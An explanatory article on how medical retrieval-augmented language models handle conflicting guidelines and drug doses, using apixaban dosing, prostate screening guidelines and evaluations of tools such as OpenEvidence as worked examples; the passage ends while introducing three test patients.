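# Conflicting clinical guidelines and drug doses in medical language models that use retrieval

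## How retrieval works in medical AI and why medical sources disagree

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes its answer from them. Medical RAG systems draw on clinical guidelines, drug references, journal abstracts and drug labels. Clinical guidelines are an organization's published recommendations on how to diagnose or treat a condition. Drug references, such as Lexicomp or the British National Formulary, list doses, warnings and interactions and are kept up to date. A label is the prescribing information that a regulator has approved for a medicine, called the Summary of Product Characteristics in Europe.

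Developers adopted retrieval because what a model learns in training, called "parametric knowledge", goes out of date. *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 67 systems, lists clinical guidelines and drug updates among the things a model without retrieval can miss. Retrieval helps with that, but medical documents often disagree about which treatment or dose to give. A source conflict exists when two sources give incompatible advice for the same patient and the same question. A model given both sources may choose one, blend them, or answer confidently without mentioning the disagreement.

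### One dosing question, step by step

Take a man of 74 with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. He weighs 80 kg, and his blood creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, is 2.7 mg/dL. His doctor wants to know how much apixaban, an anticoagulant, to give him. The first thing to work out is his creatinine clearance, which doctors estimate with the Cockcroft–Gault equation:

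creatinine clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), times 0.85 for women

This man's creatinine clearance is 66 × 80 ÷ 194.4, or about 27 mL/min, which counts as severe kidney impairment. The Hospitalist's *Associations of apixaban dose with safety and effectiveness outcomes* explains that US and European regulators have different dosing rules for such patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lowers the dose for a patient with poor kidney function only if he is also 80 or over or weighs 60 kg or less. The European Medicines Agency lowers it for anyone with atrial fibrillation whose clearance is between 15 and 30 mL/min. So the man should get 5 mg twice a day in the United States and 2.5 mg twice a day in Europe.

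Before a doctor asks a question, the system's builders have cut every document into passages, the short pieces of text that the system stores, ranks and gives to the model. A cut in the wrong place can separate a dose from the condition it depends on. In the English text of the European apixaban label, which the Geneesmiddeleninformatiebank (the Dutch medicines database) publishes, a line about adults with a creatinine clearance of 15–29 mL/min introduces two bullet points. The first advises caution when the drug is used for clots in the legs or lungs, or after hip or knee replacement. The second gives a dose of 2.5 mg twice daily for stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation. If a cut falls between the introductory line and the bullets, the passage with the bullets gives the atrial fibrillation dose without mentioning kidney function, and so appears to contradict the ordinary 5 mg dose elsewhere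 in the same label.

The system then indexes the passages. A neural network called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector (a long list of numbers), so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. Many systems also keep a keyword index. Passages can be searched by date, country or version only if someone adds those fields. For example, the FDA's website still has a 2014 apixaban label, under a notice that it may not be the latest one. A passage from the middle of that label can easily be indexed without the notice, leaving nothing to mark it as old.

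When the question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and scores each passage by how nearly the two vectors point the same way. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) ÷ (|q| |p|)

where q is the question's vector and p the passage's. The formula has no term for the date of a passage, the country it applies to or the patients it covers. Those affect the score only through the passage's wording, and often faintly. American and European passages about apixaban in kidney disease use much the same words, so their scores can be very close, and a turn of phrase in the doctor's question may decide which comes first. Some builders add source weighting, which means ranking or trusting documents by date, authority, country or strength of evidence as well as by relevance. Another remedy is a conflict registry, a hand-kept list of the points on which named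 sources disagree, which the system consults. Plain retrieval has neither.

The system then copies the top few passages, say five, into the prompt along with the question. If the collection has more American documents than European ones, all five passages can be American, and the disagreement between the two won't appear in the prompt. One of the five could also come from the section of the FDA's current label on treating leg and lung clots, where the dose is 10 mg twice daily for seven days and then 5 mg twice daily. That would add a third number that doesn't apply to this patient.

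In the last step, the model writes the answer. With both regulators' passages in the prompt, it can give both doses and name the countries, which is what the doctor needs. It can also merge them into something like "5 mg twice daily, reduced to 2.5 mg in severe kidney impairment", which sounds like standard advice and is correct in Europe but is wrong for this man under the American label. Calibration and abstention matter particularly at this step. Calibration is how closely a model's stated or measured confidence matches how often it is right. Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the question to a person, when an answer looks unsafe.

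A wrong dose in the final answer does not show which step failed. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 health care studies. Only 47 tested the retrieval step separately from the final answer, and 140 took place entirely offline, outside any clinical workflow. According to the review, studies in realistic settings have barely covered how systems handle contradictions. Many studies measure only the final answer, often by concordance, the share of answers that match a chosen reference standard. If that standard is the American label, a system that answers 2.5 mg for the man above is marked wrong, even if it reported the European label accurately. In 41 studies a language model graded the answers of other models (model as judge), and only 15 of those reported any measure against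 the grader's bias.

### The kinds of source conflict

Guidelines conflict with one another. For adults with chronic kidney disease, KDIGO, an international body that writes kidney guidelines, recommended in 2024 a systolic blood pressure below 120 mmHg if the patient tolerates it. The European Society of Cardiology recommended 120–129 mmHg that year for most patients on treatment, so a reading of 124 mmHg meets its target but is too high for KDIGO's. *Renoprotective vs. Antihypertensive Dosing of Renin–Angiotensin System Inhibitors in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Maciejczyk, Dworakowska and Bujalska-Zadrożny, 2026) cites both recommendations.

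Newer versions of a document also conflict with older ones. A superseded recommendation, which a later version has replaced, stays in circulation as long as the old file does. The FDA's 2025 apixaban label includes doses for children from birth onwards, which the 2014 label lacks. A system that retrieves only the 2014 label will not find a dose for children.

Drug references conflict with one another, sometimes over very common drugs. In *Development of the Swiss Database for dosing medicinal products in pediatrics*, Tilen, Panis and colleagues (2021) compared children's doses of intravenous gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing. The British National Formulary for Children listed 7 mg per kg every 24 hours. Frank Shann's *Drug Doses* started at 8 mg per kg and went down to 6 for children up to ten. *Nelson's Pediatric Antimicrobial Therapy* listed 3 to 7.5 mg per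 kg every 8 to 24 hours. Practice also varied among the eight Swiss children's hospitals in the project. One did not use gentamicin at all, and another gave 1 mg per kg every 8 hours for moderate infections. After two rounds of discussion, the project's experts settled on 7.5 mg per kg once a day.

Drug labels can also conflict with clinical practice. Sung Il Im, in *Standard Poster Abstracts for the 17th Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society*, followed 635 patients with atrial fibrillation and chronic kidney disease who took apixaban. Of these, 335 (52.8%) took less than the labelled dose, and they had fewer bleeding events than the others over a median of 18 months. This short abstract covers only one patient database, so it is weak evidence that the lower dose is better. But abstracts like it are in the same collections as the labels, and a search for apixaban in kidney disease can return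 both.

A retrieved document can also conflict with what the model learned in training. If most of the model's training text on apixaban predates the doses for children, the model may produce the outdated claim that no such doses exist. If the system then retrieves the 2025 label, the model's answer can draw on two incompatible sources, and the reader can see only the label.

### True and apparent disagreement

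Many pairs of doses that look incompatible are both correct. If the conflict disappears once each dose is labelled with its patient, indication (the condition it treats), unit and country, the sources do not disagree.

Indication is probably the easiest of these to lose. Sorce, Ciuppa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Oral Anticoagulants in the Cardiorenal Patient* that the rules for lowering apixaban in atrial fibrillation do not apply when a patient has a clot in the lung. The same elderly, light patient with kidney disease gets a reduced dose to prevent a stroke and a full dose to treat the clot, which they call "counter-intuitive, but correct". The maximum dose of the blood pressure drug lisinopril also depends on the indication. In the Polish labels that Maciejczyk and colleagues examined, it was generally 20 mg a day for protecting the kidneys and between 40 and 80 mg for high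 blood pressure. KDIGO tells doctors to use the highest approved dose that the patient tolerates, so a system has to identify the indication to find the right maximum.

Differences in units and dosing intervals also create false conflicts. The options for gentamicin in the American *Red Book* include 2.5 mg per kg every 8 hours and 7.5 mg per kg every 24 hours. Without the intervals, these doses appear to differ threefold, but both total 7.5 mg per kg a day. Attaching the 8-hour interval to the 7.5 mg per kg dose is dangerous because it triples the intended daily amount.

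Sources sometimes give doses in different units and also recommend different amounts. *Pharmacosimulation of delays and interruptions during administration of tirofiban* compares European and American regimens for tirofiban, a drug that stops platelets from clumping. The European loading dose is 0.4 µg per kg per minute for 30 minutes, or 12 µg per kg in total. The American one is 25 µg per kg within five minutes, about double. The regimens also differ for patients with reduced kidney function. European advice is to lower the dose when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min, while American advice is to lower it at 60 mL/min or below.

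Differences between countries are harder to resolve. A doctor in Ohio and a doctor in Lyon each have one apixaban label in force, so a system that asks where the user works can give each of them a straightforward answer. But the better dose for the 74-year-old doesn't depend on which country he is in, and the regulators disagree about what it is. For patients on dialysis, they even disagree about whether to give the drug. *Stroke Prophylaxis in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation and End-Stage Renal Disease* reports that the FDA allows it, at 5 mg twice daily for most of them. The European Medicines Agency's label advises against it for lack of clinical experience.

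There is some evidence on the man's case from a study of 4,313 Americans with atrial fibrillation and severe kidney disease who had newly started apixaban, 1,705 of them on 5 mg and 2,608 on 2.5 mg. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Associations of Apixaban Dose With Safety and Effectiveness Outcomes* reports 4.9 bleeds per 100 person-years in the 5 mg group and 2.9 in the 2.5 mg group, a hazard ratio of 1.63 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.54). Rates of strokes and clots elsewhere were about equal, at 3.3 and 3.0, and so were death rates. These results favour the European dose but don't settle the matter, because doctors chose who got which dose, and the patients on 5 mg were on average eight years younger and 15 kg heavier. The American College of Cardiology's *Apixaban Dosing in Patients With AF and Severe CKD* (2023) therefore calls for randomised trials. If someone asks a medical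 AI tool what the evidence supports, as opposed to what the local label permits, it should say that the question is unresolved.

People cannot always tell true conflicts from apparent ones either. Gahr, Connemann and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonization of summaries of product characteristics (SmPCs) of drugs*, compared German labels for products with the same active substance and found discrepancies. They could not determine whether these reflected real differences between the products, such as different approved uses, or errors and missed updates. A language model with two of those labels in its prompt has less information than they had.

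### Why doses are especially vulnerable

Out of context, a dose such as "2.5 mg" loses much more of its meaning than a recommendation such as "offer an anticoagulant". A dose is the result of a calculation that may involve body weight, kidney function, dosing interval and unit, and sources can agree on the drug but differ on any of these inputs.

Kidney function causes the most trouble because it can be expressed in several ways. Laboratories usually report an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is how fast the kidneys filter blood, scaled to a standard body surface area of 1.73 m². Dosing generally requires the patient's unscaled rate, which is the reported eGFR multiplied by the patient's actual body surface area and divided by 1.73. Many drug labels instead use creatinine clearance from the Cockcroft–Gault equation, which also requires choosing which body weight to enter.

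Dworakowska, Małyszko and Bujalska-Zadrożny (2026), in *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care*, follow one patient through all this. She is 63, 157 cm tall and weighs 93 kg. Her eGFR is 56 as the laboratory reports it and 63 unscaled. Her creatinine clearance is 77 with her actual weight and 55 with a weight adjusted for obesity. She takes four medicines:

- Empagliflozin, for diabetes. The label requires a scaled eGFR of at least 60 before an increase from 10 to 25 mg. Hers is 56, so she stays on 10 mg.
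- Olmesartan, for blood pressure. The label caps the dose at 20 mg when creatinine clearance is between 20 and 60. She takes 40 mg, which is too much at 55 and acceptable at 77. The authors would consider halving it.
- Apixaban. The calculation must use actual weight, so the figure is 77, and the 2.5 mg she takes twice a day is too low. She should have 5 mg.
- Pregabalin, for pain. The daily limit is 600 mg from a clearance of 60 upwards and 300 mg from 30 to 60. She takes 450 mg, and the authors leave the choice to clinical judgement.

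A retrieval system could fetch the correct passage for each of these drugs and still get the dose wrong by comparing the threshold with the wrong measure of kidney function. The labels give little guidance on this. Of the 282 Polish labels that Maciejczyk and colleagues read, 190 set doses by creatinine clearance and none by eGFR. Three specified the Cockcroft–Gault equation, and none explained which body weight to use in it.

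The choice of equation changes many prescriptions. For the newer anticoagulants, Sorce and colleagues report that the dose changes with the equation for 4 to 34% of patients, depending on the drug. In *Clearance Confusion*, an analysis of hospital inpatients, two versions of the Cockcroft–Gault equation, one using total body weight and the other ideal body weight, led to different doses in 36% of instances.

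### How far drug references disagree

Pharmacists and doctors were measuring disagreement between medical sources long before language models. The classic comparison is *Systematic comparison of four sources of drug information regarding adjustment of dose* (Vidal, Shavit and colleagues, 2005). The researchers worked at an Israeli hospital that wanted a computerised list of drugs needing a different dose in kidney disease. They had planned to take the list from the British National Formulary (BNF), but for many drugs it gave only a general warning. So they looked up the hospital's 100 most-used drugs in three more references: *Martindale*, the *American Hospital Formulary Service* (AHFS) compendium and *Drug Prescribing in Renal Failure*.

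| Advice for kidney impairment, number of drugs | BNF | Martindale | AHFS | Drug Prescribing in Renal Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical dose change | 11 | 22 | 18 | 29 |
| Unquantified change, such as "reduce dose" | 21 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Use with caution | 5 | 16 | 21 | 1 |
| Avoid | 14 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| No adjustment | 43 | 38 | 39 | 32 |
| Drug not listed | 6 | 0 | 10 | 32 |

Individual drugs show sharper conflicts than the totals do. Of the 43 drugs that needed no adjustment according to the BNF, 11 needed it according to *Martindale*, including paracetamol and prednisone. Six drugs, including warfarin, heparin and naproxen, needed no adjustment in one reference but were listed under "avoid" in another. Some of these disagreements may be only apparent, because the references used different terms. The BNF defined moderate impairment as a filtration rate of 10 to 20 mL/min, *Drug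 Prescribing in Renal Failure* used a single band from 10 to 50 mL/min, and the other two used words like "severe" without defining them. Readers also could not check the reasoning, since the BNF cited no references for its entries on these drugs and none of the four cited any trials, cohort studies or systematic reviews. The editions are now more than twenty years old, so their individual entries are not evidence of what current editions recommend.

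Later comparisons mostly found similar results. Several report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. *Kidney function and clinical recommendations of drug dose adjustment in geriatric patients* (2013) reports values from 0.10 to 0.62 for pairs of references, most of them below 0.40. It counted missing advice as "no change necessary", on the assumption that a doctor who found no advice would not change the dose. A language model may well treat a passage that doesn't mention the kidneys the same way. *Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity and Dose Adjustment Recommendations* (2015) reports agreement of 0.346 among four sources. For neostigmine, a drug that reverses muscle relaxants, one source gave a precise adjustment, another gave an unspecified one, a third recommended no adjustment, and the fourth gave no advice.

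Rothgeb, Beckett and Daoud (2022), in *Off-label use information in electronic drug information resources*, studied uses that the FDA has not approved, for which no FDA-approved label can settle disagreements about dose. They collected 584 such uses of the 50 most prescribed drugs in the United States from six electronic resources, and 245 of the uses appeared in only one of the six. For a random sample of 50 uses that at least three resources covered, they checked how often each resource's dose matched the most common one. The match rate ranged from 37% for the AHFS compendium to 82% for Lexi-Drugs, Lexicomp's main database. These figures count entries that gave no dose as mismatches. When only entries with a dose are counted, the AHFS figure rises to 63% (10 of 16) and Lexi-Drugs stays at 82%, so even in the most consistent resource, roughly one dose in five differed from the most common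 one.

Sources can also agree closely. *Neonatal Drug Formularies*, a worldwide comparison of dosing guides for newborns, reports that doses of caffeine, morphine and gentamicin are highly similar across guides. Its explanation is that there is so little research on newborns that the guides probably rely on the same few studies. Five passages with the same dose may therefore amount to one piece of evidence, and a retrieval system that counts them as five will overestimate the certainty of that dose.

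## Retrieval from one or two guidelines: jaw surgery and prostate screening

A developer can avoid most source conflicts by giving a system only one document. Tests of such systems give the clearest measure of what retrieval adds, because no other document can contradict the right answer.

### One guideline, with and without retrieval

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) used the German guideline for mouth cancer. The German Society for Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery coordinated this 156-page document with the German Cancer Society. Two surgeons, an oncologist and a medical informatician helped develop 50 questions on it. Of the questions, 22 asked for facts, 17 for the strength of a recommendation or of its evidence, and 11 for a clinical decision. Two reviewers took the reference answers from the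 guideline.

Five language models answered every question once without retrieval and once with it. For retrieval, the researchers cut the guideline into overlapping passages and searched them by embedding and by keyword. Another model then re-ranked the 20 best candidates, and the top five went into the prompt. The researchers compared each model only with itself, so differences between models could not explain the gain.

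The main grader was a sixth language model, Claude Sonnet 5, from a company with no model in the test. It scored accuracy from 1 (completely incorrect, or contradicting the guideline) to 5 (fully in line with it), and its input did not show which answers came from retrieval. Retrieval raised the average score from 3.76 to 4.40, a gain of 0.64 points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80). The grader also flagged "content-level hallucination", meaning claims that contradict the reference answer or established knowledge, or that invent specifics. Retrieval reduced the share of answers with such a claim from 42% to 4%.

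| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with retrieval | Gain | Answers with a hallucination | Gain on 25 further questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 | 36% → 4% | 1.24 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 | 64% → 4% | 1.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 | 58% → 6% | 1.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 | 26% → 2% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 | 28% → 4% | 0.64 |

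On the 50 questions, retrieval improved the three weaker models most, and the gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were too small to distinguish from zero. Those two already scored above 4 out of 5 without retrieval, so they had less room to improve. On 25 further questions from the same guideline, DeepSeek scored 3.68 without retrieval and gained as much as Mistral. The benefit probably depends less on a model's general strength than on how much of the answer to a given question it can produce without retrieval.

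Three surgeons also graded the answers, and their accuracy scores were 0.61 points higher for answers written with retrieval than for those written without it. The researchers had deleted the citations to hide which answers used retrieval, but the surgeons guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, so their expectations may have influenced their scores. The judge's scores closely matched the surgeons', but this is weak support because the judge may share their bias. Vollmer and colleagues therefore relied most on measures from the system's logs. The retrieved passages included the relevant part of the guideline 92% of the time, and between 51% and 89% of citations, depending on the model, were grounded in the retrieved text. These figures show that the search worked and that readers can check many of the answers, but they don't show that the advice improved.

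The fall in hallucinations is harder to attribute to the judge's preferences, because it appeared in all five models and again on the 25 further questions, where the rate fell from 32% to 1%. The starting rate of 42% is less certain. In an earlier round, the study's human reviewers found hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers from memory, while the judge found them in 36%. The reviewers found more, 7.3%, in the answers of a GPT-5 system that had the guideline.

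Vollmer and colleagues also ran a small pilot on a second German guideline, which covers jaw necrosis caused by certain bone drugs. On 20 questions graded by the same judge, answers scored 1.07 points higher and hallucinations fell from 40% to 4%. Both guidelines belong to the same specialty, so the pilot provides little evidence about other fields.

Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on that in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*. They tested older models on two German guidelines, one for narrowed neck arteries and one for acute stroke. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist graded the answers to 85 questions without knowing which model wrote them. GPT-4o-mini answered 20.0% correctly without retrieval and 57.6% with it. Its share of wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. The best model with retrieval, Claude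 3.5 Sonnet, answered 70.6% correctly.

Vach and colleagues also looked at why the four models that used retrieval gave wrong answers. In 80% of cases the search had failed to supply the right text, for example because it confused surgery on the artery with stenting or because a table had become unreadable. Only 16% came from faulty reasoning about adequate passages. Similarly, when Vollmer and colleagues skipped the search and gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, it scored 4.96 with no hallucinations.

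The mouth cancer benchmark used the March 2021 guideline as both the source and the answer key, so a model that repeats it earns full marks even where the advice has since changed. The instructions to the models mentioned "current medical guidelines" without naming the German one. A model working from memory could therefore give another country's advice and lose marks, so some of the 42% may come from conflicts between guidelines rather than invention.

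### Two prostate guidelines in one system

In *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models...*, Tung, Le and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at Singapore General Hospital on two guidelines that disagree, one from the European Association of Urology (EAU) and one from the American Urological Association (AUA). Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein in the blood, and a high level can indicate prostate cancer.

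A urology specialist in training invented 44 outpatient cases under the supervision of two consultants. For each case, the system first estimated from the patient's age and illnesses whether he was likely to live another ten years. If not, or if he was over 72, it recommended no screening. For everyone else, a language model drafted one answer from the European guideline and another from the American one, then combined them. This design keeps one guideline's passages from crowding out the other's.

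The researchers ran every case five times and compared the results with those of five junior clinicians, three of them urology residents. The clinicians answered first from memory and then with any references they liked.

| | Correct answers | Unnecessary tests | Missed or late tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 210 of 220 (95.5%) | 5 | 5 |
| Clinicians, from memory | 137 of 220 (62.3%) | 43 | 40 |
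| Clinicians, with references | 163 of 220 (74.1%) | 33 | 24 |

The system's ten errors came from two cases, which it got wrong in all five runs. The repeated runs add almost nothing to the sample, so the result is effectively 42 of 44 cases correct, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 99%. In one case, the life expectancy step excluded a 72-year-old with strong risk factors, an error unrelated to retrieval. The other patient, aged 55, had a PSA of 2.8 ng/mL, which is normal under both guidelines. One European passage contained both the usual threshold of 3.0 and advice to repeat a "moderately elevated" test, and the model applied the advice without the threshold. It also called 2.8 elevated in its American draft, although nothing in the retrieved text supported that.

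The comparison with clinicians is less informative than the gap suggests. Clinicians with references spent an average of 28 seconds per case, only five more than from memory. The two guidelines are 239 and 47 pages long, so the clinicians can hardly have read much of either. The study also didn't test the model without retrieval, so its results can't show how much the guidelines added to what the model already knew.

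### Where the two guidelines differ

The American advice comes from the AUA's *Early Detection of Prostate Cancer* (2023), which the association amended in February 2026. According to Guideline Central (2026), the changed recommendations concern biopsies, so the screening advice is the same as in the version the Singapore system had. The European advice in the table comes from the current edition, EAU (2026).

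| | AUA | EAU |
|---|---|---|
| First test, average risk | May be offered at 45 to 50 | From 50 |
| First test, higher risk | 40 to 45 | 45 with a family history or African descent, 40 with a BRCA2 mutation |
| Interval | 2 to 4 years at ages 50 to 69, longer if PSA is below 1 | 2 years for men initially at risk, 8 to 10 years for most others up to 60 |
| Raised PSA (ng/mL) | Rises with age, for example 3.5 in the fifties | Most often 3.0 |
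| Life expectancy needed to benefit | About 10 years | About 15 years |

The European edition that Tung and colleagues used differs slightly on intervals. In their 2024 summary, *EAU-EANM-ESTRO-ESUR-ISUP-SIOG Guidelines on Prostate Cancer*, Cornford, van den Bergh and colleagues recommend testing men with a PSA of 2 to 3 every two years and allow men below 1 to wait up to eight years.

The AUA's numbered recommendation gives a screening interval of 2 to 4 years, but the explanatory text under the next recommendation allows a longer wait when PSA is below 1. A system that retrieves the first passage without the second will make the two guidelines seem to disagree about intervals more than they do.

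The Singapore system's first step applied the ten-year life-expectancy limit to everyone, before it searched either guideline. A man expected to live 12 years would pass this step, and Europe's stricter limit could affect his answer only if the model then found it in a passage.

Tung and colleagues marked an answer correct if it agreed with either guideline. A system that always followed the AUA and never mentioned the EAU could have scored just as well, so the 95.5% does not measure how the system handled conflict. The relevant evidence is a brief remark that the system gave both recommendations when the guidelines differed on intervals, whereas the clinicians generally picked one. That is a good result, but the article does not report how many times it happened or whether the combined answer named the guideline behind each interval.

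### One patient under both guidelines

If a healthy man of 47 with no symptoms and no risk factors for prostate cancer asks for a PSA test, the AUA guideline allows his doctor to offer him a baseline test after discussing the benefits and harms. Under the EAU guideline, testing starts at 50, so he would wait three years.

The guidelines do conflict, and asking where the doctor works doesn't always settle which to follow. Singapore, for example, is outside both associations' home regions. The most useful answer would give both starting ages, say whose they are, and mention that the American one is only a conditional recommendation. Under the study's marking rule, "test now", "wait until 50" and "a baseline test is reasonable between 45 and 50" would all be correct. The last is the American position, although it sounds like a compromise.

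Suppose he is tested at 55 and his PSA is 3.2. The EAU guideline calls for a second test after four weeks if the result is between 3 and 10 and the physical examination finds nothing suspicious. The AUA leaves the threshold to the doctor, but its guideline reports that most studies of age-specific limits use 3.5 for men in their fifties. A doctor who adopts that limit would treat 3.2 as normal and schedule the next routine test.

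### From two guidelines to a large collection

With a large collection, the models could probably still use a correct passage once they had it, but the search is likely to get worse. Vach and colleagues had only 770 passages, and in a separate test their best method put the right one among the top five 82% of the time. A collection of journal articles would contain many more passages that resemble the right one. In some tests on other subjects, retrieval lowered scores.

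A large collection would also contain more positions on the same question. Albers, Franiel and colleagues (2025), in *The Early Detection, Diagnostic Evaluation, and Local Treatment of Prostate Cancer*, describe new German advice to measure PSA at 45 and base the screening interval on the result. UroToday (2026) reports that American bodies recommend intervals ranging from one or two years to four or more.

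The documents being searched would also include old and inaccurate accounts of the two guidelines. *Future Prospects in the Diagnosis and Management of Localized Prostate Cancer*, from 2013, reports that the AUA advised against routine screening for average-risk men aged 40 to 54. That recommendation has been superseded, but a search about the 47-year-old could easily return it. *Advances and Challenges in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* gives the EAU's screening ages as 55 to 69, although the EAU's own text starts at 50. A table in *Prostate cancer diagnosis and management* gives the EAU's interval as "every 2 yrs", leaving out the much longer intervals for men at low risk. With passages like these, a model's prompt could cite the same urological association on both sides of a question.

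The Singapore method drafts one answer per guideline, so someone must first decide which guidelines to use and which editions are current. In a collection of thousands of documents, that selection is most of the work. The AUA also prohibits users of its website from uploading its content to language models and other AI tools. A developer without a licence may have to rely on articles that summarise the guideline, including inaccurate ones.

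## Drug doses from clinical search tools: OpenEvidence and the kidney-dosing tests

OpenEvidence, launched in 2022, is a commercial search tool that answers clinicians' medical questions from a large collection of documents, with citations. A review of the product, *OpenEvidence*, reports founder Daniel Nadler's claim that the company trained it only on material it had the right to use. At first that meant documents the US government publishes freely, such as those of the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Later the company licensed journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) lists other partners, including the JAMA Network of journals, Cochrane (systematic reviews) and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (American cancer guidelines).

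Licences solve the problem that the AUA's terms create for developers, but they do nothing about disagreement between the sources.

Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a *JAMA* study of 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence. They submitted 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026, and monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. A Swiss blog post on the same study, *OpenEvidence* (2026), reports that 33.1% of the questions were about treatment and 13.9% about diagnosis, although most published tests of such tools cover diagnosis and exam questions. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of doctors' questions fell outside their own field, where they are less likely to notice a wrong answer. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study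 did not measure whether the answers were right.

### Real citations and two wrong answers

OpenEvidence's citations are nearly always genuine. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 150 standard prompts and checked all 4,979 references returned, about 33 per answer. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. They did not check whether the references supported the claims in the answers.

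Jessica Bergsbaken, Paije Wilson and three colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined that question in a 2026 paper in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. They reviewed earlier research on OpenEvidence and put drug-treatment questions to it. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (Smith, 2026) describes two of the failures they found. One answer gave a dangerously high dose of a heart medication. Another, on managing a miscarriage, summarised research that did not apply to the question. *Article of Interest* (WHSLA, 2026), a note from a Wisconsin association of health librarians, highlights the paper's findings on the tool's inaccurate summaries of its sources, a problem that earlier research had largely overlooked.

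Both failures could have happened without a conflict between sources. The search may have returned the miscarriage research simply because it resembled the question. The heart-drug dose could have come from a passage about another use or another kind of patient, from a bad summary of the right passage, or from the model's memory. A bad summary is plausible given the paper's emphasis on summaries, but the wrong dose alone isn't enough to confirm it. Because the queries were selected, they also can't be used to estimate how often doctors get answers like these. Bergsbaken advises using the tool alongside other resources, and checking a drug reference would probably expose a dose that is far too high.

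### Where the tool did best

OpenEvidence did much better in a 2026 study by Surbaugh and Moeller, which Pharmacy Times summarises. They asked four tools how to start patients on long-acting antipsychotic injections, which release a drug over weeks or months, and what to do when a patient misses one. OpenEvidence was 95% accurate and ChatGPT was 40% accurate. OpenEvidence gave only one wrong answer, which implies just 20 queries, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. Most of the tools' errors were on the missed-dose questions, where the right step depends on the product and on how late the patient is. These questions still suit retrieval because each product's label usually has a rule for late injections, which probably leaves less room for sources to disagree than in kidney dosing.

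Ipema and colleagues tested five chatbots on 30 questions that drug-information pharmacists had already answered. Three pharmacists graded the chatbots' answers on a 25-point scale. OpenEvidence had the highest average, 17.82, and ChatGPT averaged 15.72, but every chatbot scored significantly below the pharmacists. The scale covers completeness, evidence, relevance and false information, so a lost point does not necessarily mean a wrong dose.

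The tool's answers may also fit American practice better than practice elsewhere. For *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, Oman and Uruguay, searched for ten common conditions and gave their location in each query. They rated about 88% of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate. Answers agreed better with management guidelines when the search came from the United States. The study had only 80 evaluations, and the authors graded the answers themselves. But a mainly American document collection could well produce this pattern, and adding a location to the question would not help much if it has few documents from that country.

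The largest public dispute about OpenEvidence is over how it compares with general models. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that a study in *Nature Medicine* found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered medical questions better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another clinical tool. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias. According to Spichak (2026), the company also claimed that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that they did not disclose this request or that it had been refused.

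The company's technical objection was that general models may already have been trained on two public question sets in the study, HealthBench and MedQA. Two experts who were not involved in the study found its other comparison, on a separate set of clinical questions, the most compelling part. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that OpenEvidence itself announced a perfect score on MedQA in September 2026. Spichak also reports that the makers of UpToDate objected to the study's lack of a rigorous clinical reference standard. In dosing tests, the choice of standard can change the result considerably.

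Doximity, a competitor of OpenEvidence, also ran its own dosing test, which Hughes (2026) covers in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*. Doximity's new dose checker outperformed general models, but this is weak evidence because the company was testing its own product.

### Six tools and three patients

In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested OpenEvidence and five general tools on antibiotic doses for three imaginary patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Two of the patients were also on continuous kidney replacement therapy, in which a machine filters the blood around the clock. Both the injury and the machine change how fast a drug leaves the body, and there is little research on the right doses. The researchers marked the same answers against two standards.

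- A woman of 25, weighing 60 kg, has made no urine for 24 hours. Her creatinine has doubled in a day, from 1.5 to 3.0 mg/dL. She needs cefepime.
- A boy of 11, weighing 35 kg, is on the machine after complications from a bone marrow transplant and makes no urine. He also needs cefepime.
- A girl of 2, weighing 10 kg, has kidney and liver failure. Her machine runs at a very high flow to clear ammonia from her blood, and she still makes urine. She needs meropenem.

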